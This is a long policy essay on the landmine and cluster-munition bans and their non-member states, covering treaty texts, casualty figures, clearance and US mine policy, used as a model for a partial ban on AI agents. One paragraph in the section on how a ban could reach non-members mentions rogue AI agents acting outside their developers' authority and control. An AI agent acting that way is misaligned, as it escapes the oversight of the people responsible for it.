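# The landmine and cluster-munition bans without the major military powers, and what they suggest for a partial ban on AI agents

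## The two treaties, the states outside them, and how a ban might reach non-members

The Ottawa Convention of 1997, which campaigners usually call the Mine Ban Treaty, bans antipersonnel mines outright. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008, or Oslo convention, does the same for cluster munitions. Most states have joined at least the Ottawa Convention, but the United States, China, Russia and India have joined neither. These four are holdouts, meaning non-members whose military power affects what a treaty can achieve. Their absence makes each treaty a partial ban, which is a full prohibition that binds only some of the states able to build or use what it prohibits.

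### The weapons

An antipersonnel mine is a small explosive device, laid on or just under the ground, that goes off when a person steps on it, touches it or comes close. Nobody chooses the target at the moment of the explosion, and the mine can still go off after a ceasefire. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (2025), a network of non-governmental organisations, notes in *Landmine Monitor 2025* that mines laid against enemy soldiers can still kill civilians decades later. Armies value mines because they slow infantry and guard ground that there are too few soldiers to watch.

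A cluster munition is a shell, rocket, missile or bomb that opens, usually in the air, and scatters many small explosive submunitions over a wide area. During the attack the submunitions fall on everyone in that area, and those that fail to explode remain on the ground and act much like mines. Human Rights Watch (2026), summarising *Cluster Munition Monitor 2026*, reports at least 1,063 casualties in 2025. Civilians made up 87 percent of those whose status investigators could establish.

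The figure for mines is larger and harder to interpret. Human Rights Watch's (2026) summary of *Landmine Monitor 2026* reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020. That total includes casualties from explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells, which the Ottawa Convention does not ban. Of the 6,279 casualties in 2024, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines attributed 1,540 to factory-made antipersonnel mines and 2,077 to improvised mines that the victim set off. The total is therefore a poor measure of the treaty's effect, and it rises and falls with wars that have little to do with treaty membership.

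### How willing states wrote the treaties

Before 1996 the obvious place to regulate landmines or cluster munitions was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN framework to which the major military powers belong. Its members decide by consensus, so any one government can block a decision. On 3 May 1996 a CCW review conference adopted stricter rules on mines, Amended Protocol II, which still let armies use antipersonnel mines. An Austrian delegate, frustrated with the pace, had already sketched a total ban on his own initiative.

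The governments that wanted a ban then left the existing talks and met in Canada, where they issued the Ottawa Declaration on 5 October 1996. In December the UN General Assembly urged states to pursue a binding treaty, by a vote that the Bulgarian government records as 155 to none with 10 abstentions. The United States had been the first country to introduce such a resolution, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in its *Frequently Asked Questions* on the UN votes. Experts reviewed a draft in Vienna in February 1997. According to lagen.nu, a Swedish legal database, 154 countries attended a conference in Brussels that June, and on its last day 97 governments signed a declaration calling for formal negotiations on the Austrian text. The signatories accepted the aim of a comprehensive ban before those negotiations began.

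Delegates met in Oslo on 1 September 1997 to negotiate the landmine convention, and 89 states adopted it on 18 September. The Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, reports that the United States participated fully and that the pro-ban states overwhelmingly rejected its late amendments. In Ottawa, 122 countries signed the treaty on 3 December, and it entered into force on 1 March 1999.

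The ban on cluster munitions came about the same way ten years later. In the Oslo Declaration of 2007, a group of states promised to conclude a treaty outside the CCW by the end of 2008. *2008 Final Document of Convention on Cluster Munitions* (Irish Department of Foreign Affairs, 2008) lists the conferences in between: Lima in May 2007, Vienna in December, and Wellington in February 2008. The final conference opened in Dublin on 19 May 2008 and had a text by 30 May. CCW members spent nearly seven weeks that year on cluster munitions without reaching an agreement. They tried again in 2011, when the United States led an effort for a weaker protocol and Russia backed it after years of opposing any talks on the subject. That attempt failed in November, according to *Russian Federation*, a profile by the campaigners' research arm, the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor.

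Both processes achieved a complete prohibition quickly by dropping the requirement that everyone agree. The Dublin text was still a compromise. The Oslo Declaration had covered only cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", which left delegates to argue over which weapons that phrase excluded.

### What the texts prohibit

The two treaties share the same core obligations. The Ottawa Convention, as published by the UN Mine Action Service (UNMAS), and the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2010) both open with an undertaking "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon, to develop or produce it, to stockpile it, or to transfer it to anyone, directly or indirectly. The ban therefore applies in war as well as in peace. Members also may not assist, encourage or induce anyone else, including non-members, to do these things. Each member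 must pass laws, with criminal penalties, against banned activity by persons or on territory under its jurisdiction. Neither treaty allows reservations, which let a state join a treaty but exempt itself from parts of it.

How much these treaties prohibit depends on their definitions. The Ottawa Convention defines an antipersonnel mine as one designed to explode from the presence, proximity or contact of a person. This excludes mines designed to be set off by vehicles, even if they carry an anti-handling device that detonates the mine when a person tries to lift or disturb it. The same mine can also be allowed or banned depending on how it is triggered. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines gives the example of the MOB, a Russian directional mine that a soldier can fire by command or leave for a victim to trigger. The convention prohibits only the victim-triggered mode.

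The Oslo convention defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition that releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It exempts munitions that dispense smoke, flares or chaff, those made only for air defence, and those with electrical or electronic effects. The contested exemption is for advanced weapons that attack individual targets. To qualify, a munition must pass all five parts of a cumulative test:

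- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each can detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic mechanism that destroys it if it fails to explode;
- each also has an electronic feature that disables it for good, for instance when a battery runs out.

A munition that fails any part of the exemption's test is banned. The drafters tied the exemption to the two harms that had prompted the treaty, wide-area effects and duds, so a manufacturer cannot qualify by promising only a low failure rate.

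The remaining duties differ in their timetables, and on one point in substance.

| | Ottawa Convention | Oslo convention |
|---|---|---|
| Ratifications needed for entry into force | 40 | 30 |
| Deadline for destroying stocks | 4 years, with no extension | 8 years, with extensions of up to 4 years |
| Deadline for clearing contaminated land | 10 years, with renewable extensions of up to 10 years | 10 years, with extensions of up to 5 years |
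| Clause on joint operations with non-members | None | Article 21 |
| Notice of withdrawal | 6 months | 6 months |

Article 21 exists because many of the governments in Dublin expected to keep fighting alongside the United States. It permits members to take part in military operations with non-members that might use cluster munitions. A member still may not use, acquire, stockpile or transfer the weapons itself, and it may not expressly request their use where it alone controls the choice of munition. On a plain reading, an officer who calls for air support and leaves the choice of bomb to an ally's pilot complies with the text. But the article also requires each member to tell non-members in such operations about its own duties and to make its best efforts to discourage them from using cluster munitions. The Ottawa Convention contains neither provision, so its members must work out for themselves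 what "assist" means when an ally lays mines.

Both treaties have weak enforcement. Under the Ottawa Convention, a member that suspects another of a breach can ask for clarification through the UN Secretary-General and expect an answer within 28 days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, a majority of members can send up to nine experts on a mission of up to 14 days. The members may then request or recommend measures, but they cannot punish the state. The Oslo convention lets members seek clarification and refer disputes to the International Court of Justice, and leaves any further procedure to later meetings. In practice, campaigners do most of the checking through the Monitor's yearly reports, and they say their work is not "a technical verification system or a formal inspection regime".

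A member of either treaty can leave by notifying the other members, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, and explaining its reasons in full. The withdrawal takes effect six months after the Secretary-General receives the notice. If the state is in an armed conflict by then, its obligations last until the conflict ends. A government that fears invasion therefore has to give notice at least six months before the war starts. Ukraine, already at war, could not leave, and in July 2025 it announced that it would "suspend the operation" of the Ottawa Convention. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, in Arms Control Today, reports that the other members rejected this and affirmed that the treaty allows no suspension.

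### Who belongs

In late 2026 the Ottawa Convention has 162 states parties, meaning states that have accepted its obligations in full, down from 166 a year earlier. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew, while Lebanon joined. *Preliminary Casualty Data* (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, 2026) reports that Lebanon deposited its instrument of accession on 1 May 2026 and that the treaty takes effect for it on 1 November. The Monitor counted 31 non-members in November 2025, so there are now 35. Besides the four large powers, they include Pakistan, Israel, Iran, Egypt, Myanmar, Vietnam and both Koreas, and so many of the states with a disputed border or a recent war.

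The Oslo convention has 112 states parties and 12 signatories, which have signed but not ratified it. Human Rights Watch and others sometimes count both groups as members, for a total of 124, but only the 112 states parties have taken on the full duties. Ukraine belongs to the Ottawa Convention but never joined the Oslo convention, so the same army can face a ban on landmines but not on cluster munitions.

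In November 2025 all 31 of America's NATO allies belonged to the Ottawa Convention, though the United States did not. Five of them, all on NATO's eastern flank, have since withdrawn, leaving 26 in the convention.

### The weaker rule, and why the four powers stayed out

The United States, China, Russia and India remain outside the mine ban but have accepted Amended Protocol II, the product of the 1996 review conference, which regulates antipersonnel mines and lets armies keep them. India reports that, to comply, it stopped producing undetectable mines and made its existing stock detectable. The protocol also sets standards for marking mined areas, which the Ottawa Convention uses for land awaiting clearance. Human Rights Watch (2022) counted 106 parties to the protocol and observed that its rules on antipersonnel mines mattered for only ten of them, since the other 96 had accepted the full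 ban. Lebanon, one of the ten, has since joined the ban. Cluster munitions have no similar protocol because the attempt to agree on one in 2011 failed, so only the general law of war governs how states outside the Oslo convention use them.

**The United States** has based its objection to the mine ban on the defence of South Korea. In June 2022, President Joe Biden's administration announced a policy that accepted most of the Ottawa Convention's requirements but kept an exception for the Korean Peninsula. On cluster munitions, the United States sought limits under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) instead of a ban.

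**China** says it cannot join the Ottawa Convention because of its national defence needs, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy*. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs still endorses the convention's purposes, and in 2025 China praised Amended Protocol II for balancing humanitarian concerns against "legitimate military needs". China objects to the Oslo convention because states negotiated it outside the UN, according to the Monitor's account of Chinese policy on cluster munitions.

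**Russia** told the General Assembly in 2020 that it considers antipersonnel mines an effective way to secure its borders, in a statement quoted in the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's mine-ban profile *Russian Federation*. Its Permanent Mission to the United Nations added that the Ottawa Convention has no tools against states that break it, and that other governments drafted the cluster treaty hastily and outside the UN. Russia also maintains that cluster munitions are lawful and that humanitarian harm comes from using them improperly, as Reuters reports in *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine*.

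**India** supports a world free of antipersonnel mines in principle. In *India's Explanation of Vote*, the Permanent Mission of India to the United Nations (2025) says that eliminating the mines depends on having affordable alternatives that can do the same defensive work, and it cites the needs of states with long borders. India also stayed outside the cluster-munition ban, and the Monitor's researchers found evidence that it was producing cluster munitions in 2025 and 2026.

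These explanations deserve some suspicion. Russia's changed between 2017, when it did not rule out joining the Ottawa Convention, and 2020, when it called joining "not advisable". Its point about enforcement has substance, since the convention lacks penalties. But the Russian ambassador Gennady Gatilov told the state news agency TASS that the CCW was "far more robust and effective", and the CCW gives every large power a veto over new rules. The procedural complaint is nearly the same as the military one, because a forum where the holdouts could block a ban would not have produced one.

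Votes on the annual General Assembly resolution supporting the Ottawa Convention are another measure of non-members' attitudes, though a weak one, because a vote in favour commits them to nothing. China's foreign ministry says the country has voted in favour every year since 2005, and the Convention's records show that it did so again in 2025. The United States and India abstain. Russia abstained for most of the treaty's life and in 2024 cast the only vote against. Votes in favour rose from 142 in 1997 to a high of 173 in 2024, when Russia was laying mines across Ukraine on a scale not seen for decades.

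### Five ways a ban could reach a non-member

A treaty does not legally bind a state that never joined it, but there are five plausible ways it could still affect that state.

The same routes matter for a ban on AI agents that the United States and China did not join. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and acts through tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, with little human direction. A rogue agent is one that acts outside its developer's or operator's authority and control. An agent can go rogue without any government intending it, so a ban on agents should be judged by whether it changes what non-members build and run, and how carefully they do so, as much as by whether it changes what they decide to use.

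**Stigma on use.** If most governments treat a weapon as illegitimate, a non-member that uses it harms its political standing and reputation. Human Rights Watch (2011) claimed that this effect was strong, arguing that most of the eleven states that had accepted Amended Protocol II but not the Ottawa Convention were complying with the ban in practice by not using, producing or exporting antipersonnel mines. The organisation co-founded the mine-ban campaign, so it had an interest in making this claim. A state at peace also has little reason to lay mines, so its restraint doesn't show that it fears disgrace. The effect of stigma can be seen only when a non-member at war has mines and a use for them but doesn't lay them, or at least hides that it does.

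**Loss of suppliers and buyers.** Members may not sell or acquire the weapon, so non-members can't buy it from them and foreign manufacturers can't sell it to them. The effect should be largest on small armies that import the weapon. A large power that makes its own weapons for its own forces loses some export revenue and the lower unit costs of longer production runs, but the loss may be too small to notice. Non-members can also shrink the market voluntarily, as India does with its moratorium on exporting antipersonnel mines.

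**Loss of investors** is a less certain route because neither treaty mentions investment. It depends on governments reading the ban on assistance to cover investment, or on banks and pension funds deciding to stay away regardless. A listed company with many other products may give up a small weapons line to keep its shareholders, but a state arsenal has no shareholders.

**Friction with allies who are members** can create practical problems for a state outside the treaty. If an American commander wants to store cluster munitions at a base in a member state, or move them through that state, its government has to accept the risk of breaking the treaty's ban on assistance. This pressure should be strongest on the United States, because many NATO states belong to each treaty. Russia has fewer such allies, although Belarus is a party to the Ottawa Convention. Article 21 weakens the pressure for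 cluster munitions by allowing members to join military operations with non-members, and the withdrawals from the Ottawa Convention weaken it for mines.

**Pressure at home** can come from legislators, veterans, doctors and churches in a non-member state, without any foreign government's involvement. A treaty gives them a finished text to campaign for and a list of comparable countries that have accepted it. Two of the six organisations that founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992 were American groups, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. They could lobby Congress openly. Campaigners in Moscow or Beijing have far less freedom to lobby their governments, so if this route works in any of the four powers, it should work first in the United States.

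## What the bans changed among their members

Any effect of the two treaties should appear first among the states that joined them. The members' record appears good, but it is harder to say how much of it the treaties caused, because the states most willing to give up a weapon are also the most likely to sign a ban on it.

### Stocks, use and the known breaches

According to Human Rights Watch, 94 states have finished destroying their antipersonnel mines under the Ottawa Convention, more than 55 million in all. Of the 162 current members, 157 declare that they have no stocks. *Cluster Munition Monitor* reports that 42 states have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions under the Oslo convention. It has not confirmed any use of cluster munitions by a state party since governments adopted the convention in 2008.

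The number of member states overstates how much they gave up. If 157 members have no stockpile and 94 states destroyed some mines, then at least 63 members presumably had nothing to destroy, and the stockpile article required only a declaration from them. Members may also keep the minimum number of mines they need for training and research. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) lists 62 that did so, among them Bangladesh and Finland with more than 12,000 each. That is enough to train deminers but too few to defend much of a land border.

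The best-documented breaches are missed deadlines. Belarus, Greece and Türkiye failed to destroy their stocks by 1 March 2008, and Ukraine missed its deadline of 1 June 2010. Türkiye finished in 2011 and Belarus in 2017. Greece and Ukraine still hold banned mines. In 2024 Greece began sending its stock to Croatia for destruction, but the transfers paused in 2025.

Using mines is the more serious breach. Yemen's government admitted in 2013 that its forces had laid mines near Sanaa during the 2011 uprising. Ukrainian rockets appear to have scattered antipersonnel mines around the Russian-held city of Izium in 2022, and researchers have reported wider Ukrainian use since 2024. A few other members have faced accusations. This is a short list for some 160 states over a quarter of a century, though most of those states were at peace and had no reason to lay mines.

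### Clearance

Since 1999, 32 members have cleared all the antipersonnel mines they knew of on their territory. Oman declared completion in 2025 and Croatia in March 2026. But clearance has been far slower than the ten-year deadline implies. In 2014 a review conference in Maputo set 2025 as the target for all members, and by late 2025 only five more had finished. Landmine Monitor reports that of the 32 members that still had clearance deadlines, 26 had been working on clearance for twenty years or longer.

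Members returned about 1,115 square kilometres to use in 2024. Four-fifths of that land came from non-technical survey, in which teams check records, interview residents and remove land from the list of suspected minefields when they find no evidence of mines. Residents benefit because they can stop avoiding safe fields, but the figure partly reflects corrections to old maps rather than mine clearance. The area that deminers physically cleared fell sharply from the two previous years, and the researchers found no satisfactory explanation. They recorded the destruction of at least 105,640 antipersonnel mines. Members declared less land safe in 2025 than in 2024, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

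### Casualties since 1999

Recorded casualties fell for most of the treaty's first fifteen years. Landmine Monitor (2009) put them above 8,000 a year from 1999 to 2003 and just over 7,000 in 2005. By 2011 they had fallen to 4,474, according to a campaign statement on CPNN, a peace-news site. The low came in 2013. Voice of America quoted Megan Burke, an editor at Landmine Monitor, calling it "possibly the best measure of how successful the Mine Ban Treaty has been".

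Two years later the total had almost doubled. Mines Action Canada's *Landmine Monitor 2016 released* (2016) attributed the jump mainly to armed conflicts in Libya, Syria, Ukraine and elsewhere. The treaty had not changed, which suggests that other factors also affect the total and that the treaty should not be credited with the whole of the earlier fall.

Researchers also keep finding cases after they publish. The count for 2013 was 3,308 in Landmine Monitor (2015) and 3,457 in Landmine Monitor (2019). Landmine Monitor (2018) raised the total for 2016 by more than 800, and Humanity & Inclusion's *Landmine Monitor 2019 report* (2019) gives further small revisions. The table shows both the earlier and later counts where they differ.

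| Year | Earlier or only count | Later count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 9,220 | | Landmine Monitor |
| 2006 | 6,573 | | Mines Action Canada |
| 2007 | 5,473 | | Landmine Monitor |
| 2008 | 5,197 | | Landmine Monitor |
| 2011 | 4,474 | | CPNN |
| 2012 | 3,628 | 4,325 | CPNN; Voice of America |
| 2013 | 3,308 | 3,457 | Landmine Monitor; Landmine Monitor |
| 2014 | 3,678 | | Landmine Monitor |
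| 2015 | 6,461 | 6,971 | Mines Action Canada; Humanity & Inclusion |
| 2016 | 8,605 | 9,439 | Landmine Monitor; Humanity & Inclusion |
| 2017 | 7,239 | 7,253 | Landmine Monitor; Humanity & Inclusion |
| 2018 | 6,897 | | Landmine Monitor |
| 2020 | 7,093 | | International Campaign to Ban Landmines |
| 2021 | 5,544 | | International Campaign to Ban Landmines |
| 2022 | 4,709 | | International Campaign to Ban Landmines |
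| 2023 | 5,757 | | International Campaign to Ban Landmines |
| 2024 | 6,279 | | International Campaign to Ban Landmines |
| 2025 | 6,929 | | Human Rights Watch |

Each total counts casualties from antipersonnel, antivehicle and homemade mines and from explosive remnants, provided that a person or vehicle set the device off. Many of these devices were in the ground before the treaty existed. In Landmine Monitor's breakdown of casualties between 1999 and 2008, antipersonnel mines caused 30 percent, mines of unspecified type 13 percent, and explosive remnants other than submunitions 44 percent, the largest share. So a ban on antipersonnel mines could directly affect between 30 and 43 percent of casualties, although deminers who come for the mines usually remove other ordnance too.

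Old explosives can also raise the total after a war ends. Syria's casualties rose from 1,015 in 2024 to 1,602 in 2025. A *Landmine Monitor 2026* co-author told reporters that the rise was due to civilians returning after the fall of the Assad government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

Changes in recording distort the trend in both directions. In 1999 researchers identified about 9,000 casualties and estimated that another 7,000 to 13,000 had gone unrecorded. For 2014 they identified 3,678 and estimated that another 1,200 to 1,500 were missing. With the estimates included, the total fell from at least 16,000 to about 5,000, a steeper drop than in the recorded figures alone.

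But war was making casualties harder to count when the recorded total was at its lowest. Yemen's recorded casualties fell from 263 in 2012 to 24 in 2014, and Landmine Monitor suggested that insecurity had partly prevented data collection there. It had enough detail to count only 19 casualties in Ukraine in 2014, although other reports implied hundreds.

The latest rise in casualties is also hard to interpret. In June 2026 the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor had a preliminary count of 745 casualties for Myanmar in 2025, and by November it had raised the count to 1,891. That revision of 1,146 is larger than the worldwide increase of 650 between 2024 and 2025.

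Annual casualties in member states fell from 4,543 in 2018, about two-thirds of the world total, to 2,899 in 2024, or 46 percent. Over the same period, casualties in the rest of the world rose from 2,354 to 3,380. Afghanistan accounted for 1,610 of the 1,644 fewer casualties among members, with its own count falling from 2,234 to 624. The end of the main war there in 2021 explains this fall better than the treaty, which Afghanistan had joined almost two decades earlier.

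The earlier decline was broader. Landmine Monitor's *1999-2013 Casualty Trends* follows 31 members with large numbers of survivors. Their combined casualties fell from 27,674 in 1999-2003 to 19,490 in 2004-2008 and 13,224 in 2009-2013. Cambodia's annual casualties fell from 1,153 in 1999 to 154 in 2014. Yet about a third of the 31 countries' casualties from 1999 to 2013 occurred before the treaty was in force for the country concerned, and several of these countries were emerging from civil wars. Casualties rose in Colombia and Türkiye, and in Afghanistan after 2008, when fighting intensified and armed groups laid homemade mines.

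Cluster-munition casualties are counted in a separate, more erratic series. Landmine Monitor's *How many people are killed or injured by mines or cluster munitions?* gives 149 casualties for 2018. The total reached a record 1,172 in 2022, the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when neither country belonged to the Oslo convention. It was 314 in 2024 and 1,063 in 2025. Unlike the mine series, this one counts people hit during an attack as well as those harmed later by duds. Casualties from duds also appear in the mine totals (58 in 2024), so adding the two series would count them twice.

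### What clearance was worth in Mozambique

Square kilometres and casualty counts don't measure what people gain when they can use their land and roads again. The most careful evidence on this comes from Mozambique, the only country to have gone from heavy contamination, in 1992, to mine-free status, in 2015. For *Landmines and Spatial Development*, Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and Papaioannou (2025) mapped the areas that surveyors had suspected of contamination and compiled a detailed record of demining operations. They measured economic activity by each locality's brightness at night in satellite images.

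They began with an event study, which follows places through the years before and after an event, here the removal of mines. Clearance was robustly associated with brighter lights afterwards. The lights had not been growing brighter in the years leading up to clearance, which suggests that deminers were not simply going where the economy was already picking up. The lights also did not grow brighter where operators investigated land that earlier surveys had wrongly marked as mined. If this last result holds elsewhere, then of the land that treaty members released in 2024, the four-fifths released by survey probably brought much smaller economic gains than the fifth that deminers worked on.

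Comparing localities misses part of the effect, because a mined road or railway also hurts distant towns that never had a mine. The economists therefore calculated each place's market access, which in studies of this kind is a sum over all the other places it could trade with, giving more weight to those that are larger or cheaper to reach. Clearing one road can raise the sum for every town along it. To keep planners' choices about which regions to favour from skewing the results, Chiovelli and colleagues isolated the changes in market access that came from clearing mines in areas previously considered safe, far from the sites in the earlier national surveys.

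Their simulations show substantial gains for the whole economy, but only when they include market access, whose effect is much larger than the direct gain in local productivity. London Business School's *Hidden barriers to growth* describes reopening transport routes as the main mechanism. For the same reason, the simulations also show large losses where demining does not prioritize those routes.

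The Ottawa Convention does little to encourage that order. Its deadline covers every mined area, so a government hurrying to finish has some reason to start with the easy fields, even if a blocked railway is costing the country more. The Mozambican result is also limited as evidence about the treaty, because the economists measured the effect of removing mines rather than of joining a convention, and Mozambique's civil war had ended five years before the signing in Ottawa. The treaty deserves credit only for clearance that would otherwise have happened later or not at all.

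### Would the members have done it anyway?

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that high compliance often means only that governments agreed to do what they would have done without a treaty. They called an agreement deep if it moves states far from that baseline. The deeper the agreement, the more a state can gain by cheating, and the heavier the penalty needed to prevent it. By this logic, a treaty with high compliance and no penalties is probably shallow.

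The mine ban fits the description closely. Members mostly comply, the convention cannot punish those that don't, and many of the states with a contested border never joined. The cluster-munition ban fits it too, since only 42 of its 112 states parties have reported destroying any cluster munitions. Many members of the two bans were never going to use either weapon.

But the bans required much more of some members than of the average one. Britain fired cluster shells in Iraq in 2003, each carrying 49 submunitions with a self-destruct mechanism, and five years later accepted a text that outlawed those shells. Finland put off joining the mine ban for years because its army wanted mines for a 1,300-kilometre border with Russia. It joined in 2012 and then destroyed about a million of them. It has since left, and The National reports that it plans to produce another million from 2028 and that Poland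 wants almost 15 million. Finland's willingness to pay for replacements suggests that it valued the mines it destroyed. Still, the departures are what Downs and his co-authors would predict, since Finland left once its government judged that going without mines had become a large sacrifice rather than a moderate one.

Members' behaviour in wartime is also hard to explain by selection alone. Between mid-2024 and October 2025, armed groups laid mines in ten member states, including Colombia, Mali and Nigeria. Landmine Monitor lists none of the ten governments as a reported or suspected user of mines. This is fairly good evidence of restraint, although mine use in remote areas can go unseen, and an army that needs the roads open has less use for mines than the insurgents it is fighting.

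Spending on mine action reached $1.07 billion in 2024. International donors gave $761 million of that, three-quarters of it for clearance. The convention gives affected members a right to seek help, and its deadlines lead them to produce plans that donors can fund. Thirteen members had asked for more time by October 2025, and all but Argentina attached a multi-year work plan.

Yet the United States, which never joined, was one of the three largest donors, along with Germany and the European Union. Ukraine received a third of the international funding, surely more because of the invasion than its membership. Chad, Guinea-Bissau, Mauritania and Niger, members that still have mines to clear, got little or nothing. Some of this funding exists because of the treaty, but a good part would exist without it.

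Nobody can observe how the same states would have acted without the bans, so any estimate of how much credit the treaties deserve is a judgement. The table shows roughly how much of each gain the treaties would be responsible for on either reading.

| Gain among members | If most would have given up the weapon anyway | If the bans changed what they did |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction of stocks | About a fifth, mostly by bringing forward the disposal of ageing munitions | About three-quarters |
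| Clearance of mined land | About a tenth | About half |
| Fall in casualties | Under a twentieth | About a quarter |
| Non-use by members at peace | Almost none | Almost none |
| Non-use by members at war | Almost none | More than half |

The second column of shares is more convincing for stocks, because armies rarely destroy serviceable ammunition unless they have to, and Finland and Britain plainly gave up weapons they wanted. The treaties probably account for more than half of the stocks destroyed. They seem to account for about a third of the clearance, since much of the money came from outside the treaty or went to places where a war had drawn attention. The selection reading is closer to the truth for casualties. Antipersonnel mines caused well under half of them, and the ends of wars explain many of the largest falls, so the mine ban accounts for perhaps a tenth of the fall in casualties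 among its members.

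## The United States and antipersonnel mines, 1991 to 2026

A mine ban should influence the United States more than the other three holdouts, because it has allies in the treaty, active campaigners at home and no hostile land border to defend. It scattered mines in large numbers in 1991, then used almost none for over thirty years. Supporters of the ban count this restraint as one of the ban's main successes among countries that have not joined. The United States has abandoned much of that restraint since late 2024.

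### The Gulf War

American forces took more than 2.2 million landmines to the Gulf War and used 117,634, according to *Military Operations* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The report's figures by type add up to 27,967 antipersonnel and 89,667 antivehicle mines. All were scatterable mines, which aircraft or artillery spread over the surface, and they had timers set to destroy them after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The services reported no use of their older hand-laid mines, which stay live for years, although they had more than 200,000 hand-laid antipersonnel mines in the region.

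Nearly all the mines came from the Gator system, a cluster bomb that releases mines instead of ordinary submunitions. Dividing the number of mines by the number of bombs gives 72 antivehicle and 22 antipersonnel mines in each air force Gator. The antipersonnel mines are meant to stop soldiers on foot from disarming the antivehicle mines.

Aircraft dropped Gator mines on Al Jaber airbase in Kuwait, along the flanks of US forces, and around culverts, bridges and overpasses where Iraq might be hiding Scud missile launchers. The services could not give GAO any evidence that the mines had killed an Iraqi soldier, destroyed a launcher or closed a route. This is weak evidence that the mines failed, because the military had lost or destroyed many of the records and GAO did not set out to judge whether mines were useful. Still, someone would probably have recorded it if the mines had worked well.

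The records on American casualties are better. Mines caused 81 of the 1,364 casualties, 35 of them from Iraqi mines and 46 from unidentified mines. Unexploded American cluster submunitions caused another 80. Some US commanders were reluctant to use mines on ground their own troops might have to cross, partly because units had not always recorded or marked where the mines and duds were.

The Pentagon told GAO that 99.99 percent of its self-destructing mines destroy themselves. At that rate, about a dozen of the mines used in 1991 should have failed to self-destruct. Yet an army contractor clearing part of the Kuwaiti battlefield reported a very large number of dud American mines and submunitions. The Pentagon disputed the contractor's accuracy but offered no figures of its own. The failure rate matters because every US mine policy since 1996 has depended on a distinction between "persistent"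 mines, which stay live indefinitely, and "non-persistent" ones, which destroy or deactivate themselves. The Ottawa Convention bans both.

### The export moratorium and the exceptions refused at Oslo

Congress acted before any president did. In October 1992 it imposed a one-year moratorium, sponsored by Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Lane Evans, on exports of antipersonnel mines. Congress later extended the moratorium, with the Senate voting 100 to 0 in 1993 for three more years. That vote came four years before the Ottawa Convention existed, so the treaty did not cause the moratorium, though the campaign that led to the treaty contributed to it.

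In 1996, President Bill Clinton ended the use of persistent antipersonnel mines everywhere except the demilitarized zone between North and South Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Use Policy* (2022). A year later, his negotiators asked for changes to the draft convention in Oslo. They wanted an exception for Korea, an exemption for the antipersonnel mines in mixed systems such as Gator, a delay before the main obligations took effect, stronger verification, and a right to withdraw during a war.

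The dispute over mixed systems was about whether their antipersonnel mines counted as anti-handling devices, which the draft already allowed on antivehicle mines. American negotiators argued that the small mines in a Gator did the same job, since they protected the antivehicle mines from tampering. But those mines land separately and explode when a person trips them, which is what the treaty was meant to stop. An exemption would have let any army keep antipersonnel mines by packing them with antivehicle ones.

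The Korean exception was harder to refuse on the merits, because few civilians enter the demilitarized zone. The other delegations feared that granting one government an exception would lead the rest to request their own. They kept exceptions out of the text, and on 17 September 1997 Clinton announced that the United States would not sign.

### Six policies in 26 years

Since 1996, presidents have set the rules for American use of antipersonnel mines by directive. The table shows what each policy allowed.

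| Policy | Non-persistent mines | Persistent mines |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton, 1996 | Anywhere | Korea only |
| Clinton, 1998 | Anywhere until 2003, then Korea and mixed systems only | Korea only |
| Bush, 2004 | Anywhere | Korea until 2010, then nowhere |
| Obama, 2014 | Korea only | Nowhere |
| Trump, 2020 | Anywhere, if a combatant commander approves | Nowhere |
| Biden, 2022 | Korea only | Nowhere |

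The 1998 policy also set a goal of joining the Ottawa Convention by 2006 if the Pentagon could find and field suitable alternatives. In 2004, George W. Bush dropped both that goal and the 2003 deadline for non-persistent mines. His policy was stricter than Clinton's in one respect, since it set a date for giving up persistent mines in Korea as well.

Barack Obama's administration tightened the rules in two steps in 2014, according to the Stimson Center's *The US Just Gave Greater Legitimacy to Landmines*. In June it promised not to produce or acquire any more antipersonnel mines, even to replace old ones. In September it ruled out using them outside Korea, promised to destroy any stocks not needed to defend Korea, and said it would work towards joining the treaty.

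Donald Trump cancelled this policy on 31 January 2020. The White House argued that the policy could put American forces at "a severe disadvantage" in a war. The Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020) let combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US forces in a region such as the Middle East, authorise mines in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances" if the mines self-destruct within 30 days. Joe Biden restored most of Obama's policy in June 2022.

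Through all these changes, the United States kept giving Korea as the reason for staying outside the treaty, and critics doubt that it is a good one. The Stimson Center points out that the mines in the demilitarized zone now belong to South Korea, so American membership would not require anyone to remove them. Stanley Brown, a State Department official, answered in 2022 that the treaty's ban on assistance would still be an obstacle, because it would apply to American troops fighting alongside a South Korean army that relies on mines. His reading of the text is reasonable, but treaty members have fought alongside the United States on the view that joint operations alone do not amount to assistance, so the obstacle is probably smaller than he suggested.

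The administration also faced pressure at home from both sides. In September 2022 the senior minority-party members of four congressional committees wrote to it with concerns about Biden's policy. Among other things, they asked whether Russia, China or North Korea had taken any steps towards joining the convention, and whether American restraint would encourage them to do so.

### Afghanistan and Iraq

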